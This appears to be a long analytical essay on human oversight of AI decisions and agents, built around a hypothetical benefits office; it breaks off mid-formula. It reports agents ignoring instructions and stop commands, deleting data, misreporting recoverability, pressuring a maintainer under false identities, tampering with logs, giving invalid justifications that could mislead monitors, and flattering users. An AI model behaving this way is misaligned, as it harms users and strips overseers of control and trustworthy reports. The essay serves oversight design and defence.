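Some reviewers who agree with a wrong output would have made the same mistake without seeing it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 simulated consultations, some with a diagnostic assistant and some without. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56% of cases, compared with 39% for doctors who could not. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the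 assistant raised accuracy overall. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, but the comparison is still useful because without the 39% figure, a reader would attribute all 56% to automation bias.

### When reviewers trust a system too little

Reviewers can also reject good advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied this question in an experiment for the European Commission, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They paid 528 people in Italy and Germany to do sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. They then trained models to predict the results from details such as age, education and income. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to,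 earning more if the people they chose performed well.

Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw the recommendations of a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw those of a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had. Participants followed both kinds equally often. Even when one applicant had a much higher grade, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

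Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals who worked alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model it became a bias against women and also against Italians. The participants' own preferences still affected their choices in every group. Gaudeul and colleagues call the main problem algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm, rather than automation bias. The result is bad for oversight because the professionals ignored much of the useful advice and still absorbed some of the discrimination. But the experiment paid them for picking good performers, not for being fair, and an employer that rewarded fairness might get better results. In interviews, 13 of the participants said they would put their company's interests first and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the algorithm.

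Doctors have also gained little from AI systems that outperformed them. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked on difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a similar result from a study of 227 radiologists. They did not improve on average with help from an AI that outperformed most of them, because they gave its output too little weight.

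### The 2024 meta-analysis and its successors

For a time, the standard summary of this research was *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed differences in standard deviations to make studies with different scales comparable. People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the outcome depended on which of the two was better alone. The combination gained 0.46 where people were better and lost 0.54 where the AI was better.

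Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used simple classifiers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. A larger successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), nevertheless found the same pattern in newer research. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Both figures are averages over very different tasks.

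Some recent results are more encouraging. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o alone. They also did better with the AI than without it, even on questions that it could not solve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected how people learn from working with AI, a process that is difficult without feedback.

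The benefits office's system errs in 2% of cases, and its caseworkers err in 5%. When an AI is more accurate than people, people and AI together have usually done worse than the AI alone, so the city should not assume that reviewing every claim helps until its own test shows that it does.

### Evidence in favour of review

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, an experimental medical system built on a Google language model, and one without. Specialists who did not know which assessments had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with it and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37.4%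 of those made without it.

The cardiologists also reported hallucinations, statements by the model that had no basis in the records, in about 8% of cases. In one, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that no imaging report mentioned, and withdrew it when the cardiologist asked. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists identify most hallucinations, but they counted only the reported ones, so the detection rate is unknown. The specialists' ratings are better evidence, because the specialists would probably have found more errors in the assisted assessments if the cardiologists had missed many serious hallucinations. The trial shows that cardiologists did better with AMIE, but it doesn't show that they improved on AMIE's own assessments, because nobody rated those in the same way.

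Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The trial involved real patients and a system with realistic error rates, so it is a better guide to the net effect of AI in breast screening than an experiment in which 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

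A software fault provided more direct evidence that people can catch a system's mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied an American child-protection hotline whose risk tool had displayed some wrong scores. Staff, who also had their own information from the call, were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

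Differences in how easily reviewers can check an AI's output may explain much of the disagreement between studies. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where a clinician can check its output easily, for example by looking at a marked spot on an image, and least where checking it means redoing the whole problem. Nobody has tested this directly, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. If this is right, caseworkers will catch a misread payslip much more often than a poor judgement about whether two people live as a couple.

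### Ben Green's critique

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight they require, and that requiring it anyway makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts it.

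One reply is that Green's first claim is too general, since the hotline staff did notice wrong scores. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* accepts that people often fail to reduce the risks of AI and calls the EU's oversight rules "at best, empirically naïve". But it argues that overseers can also explain decisions and give people someone to appeal to, and that organisations could get better results if they decided what oversight was for and designed the work to fit.

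These replies weaken the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they do not satisfy Green's demand for evidence. Explaining a refusal well is valuable, but it does not justify the city in claiming that overseers catch its errors. In-Mind itself warns that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, even if the human changes nothing.

### Rare errors and fading skills

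People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for a target among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone who rarely finds a target comes to expect none, stops searching sooner and wants stronger evidence before reporting one.

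Radiologists seem to behave similarly. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a study in which readers examined a set of mammograms that contained far more cancers than usual. Without AI, they detected a much higher share of the cancers than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women, but they also raised more false alarms. A test that contains far more errors than reviewers usually see can therefore make them look more vigilant than they are at work.

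In the benefits office, a caseworker who spends six minutes on each claim gets one with a mistake about once every five hours. If the error rate fell to 0.2%, that would happen about once every 50 hours. Sending caseworkers only the fifth of claims with the lowest confidence scores reduces their workload. It also makes the work less boring, because about one in 17 of those claims is wrong.

Skills can also fade when people rely on AI, as Bainbridge predicted for control rooms. The clearest recent evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in total. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4%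 of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since its 95% range runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study was not randomised, so the patients or the season may explain some of the drop. It was also too short to show whether the loss lasts. Even a temporary loss would matter to a benefits office, because caseworkers judge the system's decisions with the same skills they once used to make their own. The office could have them decide some claims without the system every few months and compare their error rates over time. It would need about 435 claims in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, which is too many for one caseworker but manageable for a team.

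### Testing overseers with planted errors

A deployer can measure its own detection rate by planting errors among its reviewers' normal work and withdrawing them before they take effect. Airports use a similar method, called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tells the screener afterwards. The benefits office could proceed as follows:

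1. Copy closed claims whose correct answers experienced caseworkers have already agreed, and change the names and dates.
2. Attach wrong decisions of the kinds that the system really makes, including some that are hard to check.
3. Add them to the normal queue a few at a time. Sixty planted errors among three months of claims would raise the share of wrong decisions only from 2% to about 2.2%.
4. Keep a log that reviewers cannot see, and have the software block any letter or payment for the copies. Withdraw each one once the reviewer has dealt with it, whatever they decided.
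5. Give the same claims to other caseworkers without the system's decision, to find out how hard the errors are to spot.

Testing reviewers on copies of claims is less realistic than altering the system's output on live claims, but it avoids almost all of the risk to claimants. If the office altered the output on a live claim and then failed to withdraw the change, a real claimant would lose money because of a test.

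Staff should know that the office plants errors, but not when. Secret tests could make caseworkers feel that managers are trying to catch them out, and they might start overriding correct decisions to be safe. Showing them each planted error afterwards gives them feedback that ordinary review rarely provides. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

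If the reviewers catch 30 of the 60 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 63%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take about 385 planted errors. The results are weak evidence about individual reviewers. If ten caseworkers each saw six errors and all had a true detection rate of 50%, we should expect about one of them to catch no more than one error by chance. The office should therefore use the test to judge its oversight as a whole, not individual staff.

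Planted errors do not measure how often reviewers wrongly override correct decisions. If the office checked 1,500 correct decisions and found that reviewers had overridden 15, it would estimate a rate of 1%, with a range of about 0.6% to 1.6%. The break-even rate is also uncertain because it depends on the detection rate. With a 2% error rate, it could be between about 0.8% and 1.3%. Because these ranges overlap, the office might still not know whether review was doing more good than harm.

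Checking the overrides answers that question with less work. In the opening example, reviewers changed 198 decisions in a month. Other caseworkers could decide those claims again, without seeing either earlier answer, in about 66 hours at 20 minutes each. If they agreed with clearly more than half of the overrides, review would be reducing errors. The office would still need the planted errors to estimate how many mistakes its reviewers miss.

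Both methods require a known right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that overseers must also protect fundamental rights, and that people disagree about what a fair outcome is, for example in hiring. A planted error can test whether a caseworker notices that the system counted a loan as wages, but not whether a caseworker was right to reject a decision as unfair when reasonable colleagues disagree.

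### When reviewers fail the test

The office should set its pass mark before the test. The city has already accepted a limit of 50 wrongful refusals a month after review. The system alone makes 100, so caseworkers must catch at least half. If all 60 planted errors were wrongful refusals and caseworkers caught 30, they would match the target exactly, but their true catch rate could be as low as 37%, which would leave 63 wrongful refusals a month. They would have to catch nearly 40 for the whole range of plausible rates to lie above 50%.

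A failed test is a reason to redesign the review process if people can find the errors under better conditions. Suppose the caseworkers who never saw the system's decisions got 50 of the 60 claims right, while the reviewers who saw the decisions caught only 30 errors. The files must contain enough information, so the likely causes are the way the software presents its decisions, the time available or the reviewers' fear of overruling it. The office can change these one at a time and test again with new errors.

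Changing how AI advice is presented helped reviewers in at least one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a range of 1.4 to 13.9. The method depends on the other models detecting ChatGPT's errors, so it would help less with mistakes that all of them make.

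Giving reviewers more opportunity to investigate may not be enough for them to catch errors. Recchia and colleagues let people research an AI's answers online and found that they became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. In another of their experiments, people who read arguments for both possible answers did better when the AI was wrong, but not overall.

If the caseworkers working without the system also found only about 30 of the errors, a new screen is unlikely to help. The files may lack the necessary facts, or the errors may be too subtle for anyone to find in the time available. In that case, or if reviewers keep failing after a serious attempt at redesign, the city should stop claiming that humans oversee the individual decisions. It may still be able to claim this for the kinds of error its reviewers do catch. For the rest, it must either stop using the system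 to make the decisions or, where the law allows decisions without human review, justify the system's own error rate to the people affected. It still needs analysts to monitor the overall results and officials who can hear appeals.

The city would then have to change its letters. A claimant who reads that a caseworker checked the refusal has less reason to appeal, and an appeal may be the only remaining chance to correct the mistake.

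## Overseeing AI agents that act on their own

When a benefits system only decides claims, staff have time to catch a wrong refusal before the letter goes out. Suppose the city replaces it with an AI agent that also asks claimants for missing documents, updates their records, starts and stops payments, and sends the letters. A caseworker who reviews the agent's finished work may be too late, because the agent has already acted.

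### What changes when a system acts

An agent's mistakes can take effect immediately. If an agent misreads a claimant's bank statement, it can stop their rent support that afternoon, whereas the same mistake by a system that only gives advice has no effect until someone accepts the advice.

Mistakes also accumulate, because each step builds on earlier ones. Suppose the agent records a €900 loan from the claimant's sister as wages. It recalculates the benefit from the false figure, finds an overpayment, sends a demand and cuts the next payment to recover the money. Every later step follows correctly from the record, so a caseworker who checked only the final letter would find no error in the calculations.

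A long task also gives an agent more chances to do harm. Suppose each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, and the actions are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of 200 actions is harmful is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. If the benefits agent takes 20 actions per claim, it would do something harmful in almost one of every five batches of ten claims. To bring the risk for 200 actions below 1%, the city would need an agent that does harm only about once in 20,000 actions.

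In practice, errors are often linked, as in the loan example. If harmful actions came in groups of ten, the average number would stay the same, but only about 2% of 200-action tasks would contain any, and each of those would contain ten. Overseers would have fewer tasks to correct but much more to fix in each.

People also cannot read as fast as an agent can act. At 20 actions per claim, 10,000 claims a month produce 200,000 actions. Reading each for 15 seconds would take 833 hours, or about six caseworkers working full-time. An agent that misunderstood a new rule could misapply it to thousands of claims overnight, while a caseworker with the same misunderstanding might process a few dozen before a colleague noticed.

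Agents can also fail by doing more than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else. Similarly, if a caseworker told a benefits agent to close a duplicate claim, it might mistake the claims of two sisters living at one address for duplicates. Other causes Anthropic lists are honest mistakes about how far an action's effects reach, instructions an outsider has planted in a document the agent reads, and a model pursuing a goal of its own.

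### How people oversee agents in practice

Software developers were among the first to use AI agents every day, so much of the evidence about overseeing agents comes from programming. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They found four forms of oversight, two of which happen before the agent starts work.

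In a priori control, developers set limits in advance, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. In co-planning, the developer and agent plan the work together and divide it into small, easily tested parts. One developer had learned not to let an agent work entirely unsupervised, because it made inconsistent technical choices in different parts of a project.

Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary. The developers rarely did it, probably because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When they noticed an agent going wrong, correcting it midway often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Post hoc review, the form of oversight the developers discussed most, means checking the finished work. This was slow because they had not written the code. They also felt they had to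 read all of it again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else.

To save time, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries, expecting problems to stand out.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

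Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because agents produce more output than anyone could read. That is fair to the developers, but some shortcuts are safer than others. Tests are a good substitute for reading if a person has checked that they cover what matters. A plan is a poor substitute because an agent can depart from it. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects removes the check where the developer is least able to notice an error. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large company as the researchers. All 17 were frequent users, so less experienced people probably find oversight harder.

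Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how oversight of Claude Code, its programming agent, changes as users gain experience. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of the agent's steps among new users to 9% among experienced users. The experienced users had roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

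Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. The figures fit that reading but don't show that oversight improved, since someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt. The data also can't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. People were involved in only 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on simple ones, according to The Decoder, although mistakes in complex work are usually harder to find afterwards.

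### Should a person approve every action?

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Asking each time leads to approval fatigue, even though it seems the safest arrangement, because people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

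In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research company to do programming work with Claude Code. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

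Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, has a second AI model check the agent's actions. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the agent can read files and edit those in the project without a check, because the user can undo the edits through the project's version history. Riskier actions go to the checking model, which receives the user's instructions and the proposed action but not the agent's own explanation, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve something harmful. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and hand over to the user.

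Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so using both checks would have blocked 943. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

If these detection rates applied to the earlier example, human approval would reduce the risk of at least one harmful action in 200 actions from 18% to about 16%, and the automated check would reduce it to about 2%.

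This comparison calls for caution because Anthropic tested its own product and benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people might check a command more carefully if it could erase their own files. Anthropic also found less unrequested serious harm in real auto mode sessions than in manually approved ones (2.4% against 6.3%). But it looked only at sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and users had chosen their own settings, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

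The automated check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, Anthropic found that the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the researchers examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

This evidence makes it hard to defend asking a person to approve every routine action, but it doesn't justify removing human approval altogether. A user can undo an unwanted file edit that the automated check misses, but nobody can recover a record after its only copy is deleted. Anthropic itself still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

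People may also pay more attention when they have fewer, more meaningful decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections must reflect preferences about how to do the work, so this is only indirect evidence that people would catch dangerous plans.

In the benefits office, the most serious step is usually refusing a claim. If caseworkers spent six minutes checking each of the 2,000 monthly refusals before the agent sent the letter, they would need 200 hours a month. That is within the 280 hours two caseworkers have, and less than a quarter of the time it takes to glance at all 200,000 actions. Each check would also be far more thorough.

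Even when people approve only important decisions, they may not judge them independently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an agent that researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, their choices should have matched the assigned option no more than about half the time. The benefits office could therefore show caseworkers the evidence before the agent's proposed decision, and plant errors to test whether they catch the agent's mistakes.

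### Two incidents

In July 2025, a programming agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of a software entrepreneur who was testing the agent. The entrepreneur had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent reported that the data could not be recovered, but it turned out to be recoverable.

The entrepreneur had given a clear instruction, but no technical barrier enforced it. During development work, the agent could access live data and delete it without anyone's approval. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones, so an agent that ignores an instruction can destroy only test data.

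A year later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a more serious incident. *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

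The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse to measure what the models could do, so the results don't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. AISI was also unsure to what extent the agent believed its targets were part of a simulation.

AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and it had not limited what the agents could do online. It also had not told them to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within its limits.

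The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of the 28th, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By the time of detection, the actions had gone unnoticed for up to three days. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the cybersecurity expert Ciaran Martin identified a lack of monitoring as the common failure in that year's incidents.

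Overseers cannot fill this gap by asking an agent whether its actions are acceptable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies, and warned that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning might accept an invalid justification.

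### Teams of agents

The city might divide the work among several agents, with one reading documents, another calculating benefits and a third writing letters. Each could do its part correctly without any of them checking whether the final decision made sense.

People are less likely to act in an emergency when others are present who could act instead, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in AI agents by giving identical tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

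One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Under the instructions, the software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No software could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if each of the other patients cost only $500, the average would be $1,445. The agents had to choose how much safety to give up for lower costs.

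Teams of agents usually gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model. On a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

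On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, discover that it was missing patients, and try to fix the problem. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation fitted the news task less well, and it depends on another AI model's interpretation of the agents' records. It is still plausible, because developers train agents to keep to their assigned tasks. This training is usually desirable, since an agent that freely rewrites others' work can cause other harm.

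Many obvious remedies did not work reliably. Srinivasan and colleagues had agents review one another's work, with and without instructions to look for safety problems. They also tried telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, or requiring programmer agents to refer concerns to the manager. None of these closed the gap on the sepsis task. A group chat partly helped some models.

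The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and to make one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any part. Appointing a lead without writing the specification was next best, but the results varied between models. The specification alone helped a little. It seemed to make agents more cautious in their own parts but no more likely to test the complete program.

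Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, and their safety lead was another AI agent, so the experiment doesn't show how well a human would do the job. The result is still useful to the benefits office, which would probably achieve more by giving one of its three agents the task of checking complete decisions than by telling all three to put claimants first. The human overseers also need to follow some claims from application to payment, because a caseworker who sees only the letters has the same narrow view as the agent that writes them.

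### Choices for a deployer

The city's strongest control is to limit what the agent can do. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports a study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. An agent can break a written rule against deleting records, but it cannot delete them if its account lacks permission. The city can set permissions based on how much harm each action could do and whether it is reversible.

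| Agent's action | Can the city reverse it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Read a claimant's file | It can't take back leaked information | Give access only to claims in progress |
| Ask for a missing document | Yes, though the claimant loses time | Allow after an automated check |
| Approve a payment | Yes, until the money goes out that night | Allow up to a fixed amount |
| Refuse a claim or stop a payment | Only in part | Require a caseworker's approval |
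| Change a claimant's bank details | Often not, once money has gone to the wrong account | Require a caseworker to confirm with the claimant |
| Delete a record | Only from a backup | Give no permission |

The city can also make more actions reversible. If letters wait until the next morning, a caseworker who spots a fault in the afternoon can withdraw that day's batch. The wait would also delay approvals, so the city might send those at once and hold only refusals and demands for money. It can keep backups too, but these help only if the agent can't alter them.

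Approval points need protection from overload. If a fault doubled the number of refusals to 4,000 a month, two caseworkers would have about four minutes for each instead of six, just when they needed to look more carefully. The office normally refuses about 100 claims per working day, so it could have the software pause refusals at 150 in a day and alert a manager, who would find out why the number had risen before caseworkers approved any more.

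After AISI's incident, Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, advised companies to keep logs that an agent cannot tamper with. In that incident, when someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. For each action, the benefits office should record what the agent did, which data it used, which permission allowed it and who approved it. The office can also keep the agent's explanation, but not as a substitute for that record. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time but still sounded confident.

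Logs protect claimants only if somebody reads them. Reviewing 100 claims a month from start to finish, at 20 minutes each, would take about 33 of the 80 hours the two caseworkers have left after checking refusals. Automated monitoring can check the other claims for warning signs, such as an attempt to open files unrelated to a claim, and block the action while a person investigates.

Finally, the city needs a named person who can stop the agent, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Whoever is on duty must have a stop control that works from anywhere. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. According to SmarterArticles, it began deleting them anyway and ignored messages telling it to stop. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer it was using. A stop control should cut off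 the agent's access directly, so that it works even if the agent ignores instructions.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. For example, it may have closed a claimant's old payment but not started the new one. The city should decide in advance how to handle unfinished work. It could keep existing payments going until a caseworker has checked each open claim. It should also rehearse a stop before the agent goes live and measure the time from the stop command to the end of the last action.

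## Monitoring a system in use and responding to failures

The benefits office tested one version of its system on last year's claims. After launch, the claims, the software and the caseworkers' habits all change, so the test results gradually become outdated.

### How a tested system gets worse

Drift can begin without anyone changing the software. In data drift, the cases change, for example when a large employer closes and the office receives far more claims that involve redundancy pay. In concept drift, the right answer changes for the same kind of case, for example when a new rule treats a lodger's rent differently.

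The US Veterans Health Administration, a national hospital network, uses a model to estimate its patients' health risks. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* covers 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans between 2016 and 2021. Over time, a smaller share of the patients the model flagged turned out to be at high risk, and false positives rose, according to *From model failure to system harm*. The veterans' average age stayed at about 62, and the share who were Black rose only from 17.6% to 18.8%, so monitoring the make-up of the patient population alone would have given little sign of the problem.

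A provider can also make a system worse with an update meant to improve it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company said that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. It had no test specifically for flattery. A benefits office whose system depends on a model like this could rerun its own 1,500 test claims before accepting a new version, but it would find only the kinds of fault those claims can reveal.

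Users adapt to a system too. *From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as alerts repeat, and that doctors performing colonoscopies respond less to an AI's prompts over a series of procedures. The software may be as accurate as before, but it prevents less harm. Users can also learn to influence a system's output, as the Polish job counsellors did when they adjusted their answers to get the profile they wanted.

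### What to track

The most direct measure is a random audit. Each month the office draws some decided claims at random, and experienced caseworkers decide them again without seeing the system's answer. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists use the same method, rereading a random selection of the X-rays that software has reported as normal on its own. An audit cannot catch a mistake that comes from a gap in the file. If neither the system nor the auditor knows that a €900 deposit was a loan, both will refuse the claim, and the office will count the refusal as correct. The audit also misses people who gave up halfway through the application form, because it samples only decided claims.

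Calibration, the match between stated confidence and results, can reveal problems that other measures miss. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which a model's calibration worsened while its ability to rank patients stayed fairly stable. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes how researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee monitored a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Each month, they divided the number of patients who returned by the number the model had predicted. A ratio of 1 means the totals match. But Vanderbilt's records may omit patients who returned to a different hospital, which would make the ratio too low. The ratio can also be 1 when the model overestimates the risk for one group and underestimates it for another by the same amount.

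Breaking down results by group shows who is affected by errors, but the number of cases in each group quickly becomes small. A random monthly audit of 400 claims would include about 20 from eligible claimants with two part-time jobs. If the system got 8% of their claims wrong, four times the usual rate, the audit would still find no errors among them in about one month in five. Checking many groups also increases the chance of a false alarm. An office that tests 20 groups a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 64% chance of at least one.

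A low override rate can mean that the system is good or that staff are inattentive. Caseworkers who correct half of the system's 200 monthly mistakes and change nothing else have an override rate of 1%. If the system makes 400 mistakes a month a year later, and tired caseworkers correct a quarter of them, the rate is still 1%, but 300 mistakes remain instead of 100. Checking whether caseworkers catch planted errors and how long they spend on each file can help to show whether they are paying attention. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* includes users' response times among the measures that an organisation should choose in advance.

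Complaints arrive late and come mostly from people who know that something is wrong and feel able to object. People rarely complain about being overpaid. A fall in complaints may mean that the system has improved, or that the telephone number is harder to find on the new refusal letter. Complaints are still valuable because they contain facts missing from the files. For example, five complaints about loans being counted as wages can expose a fault that no audit of the files would find.

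### A control chart for the benefits office

Suppose the office audits 400 random claims a month. At an error rate of 2%, it expects 8 errors, but chance alone will produce 5 in some months and 12 in others. A control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s, helps separate this variation from a real change in the error rate. The office plots the number of errors each month and investigates if it crosses a limit that the number would rarely cross by chance.

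By convention, the line is three standard deviations above the expected number. For an audit of *n* claims with an error rate of *p*, the standard deviation is

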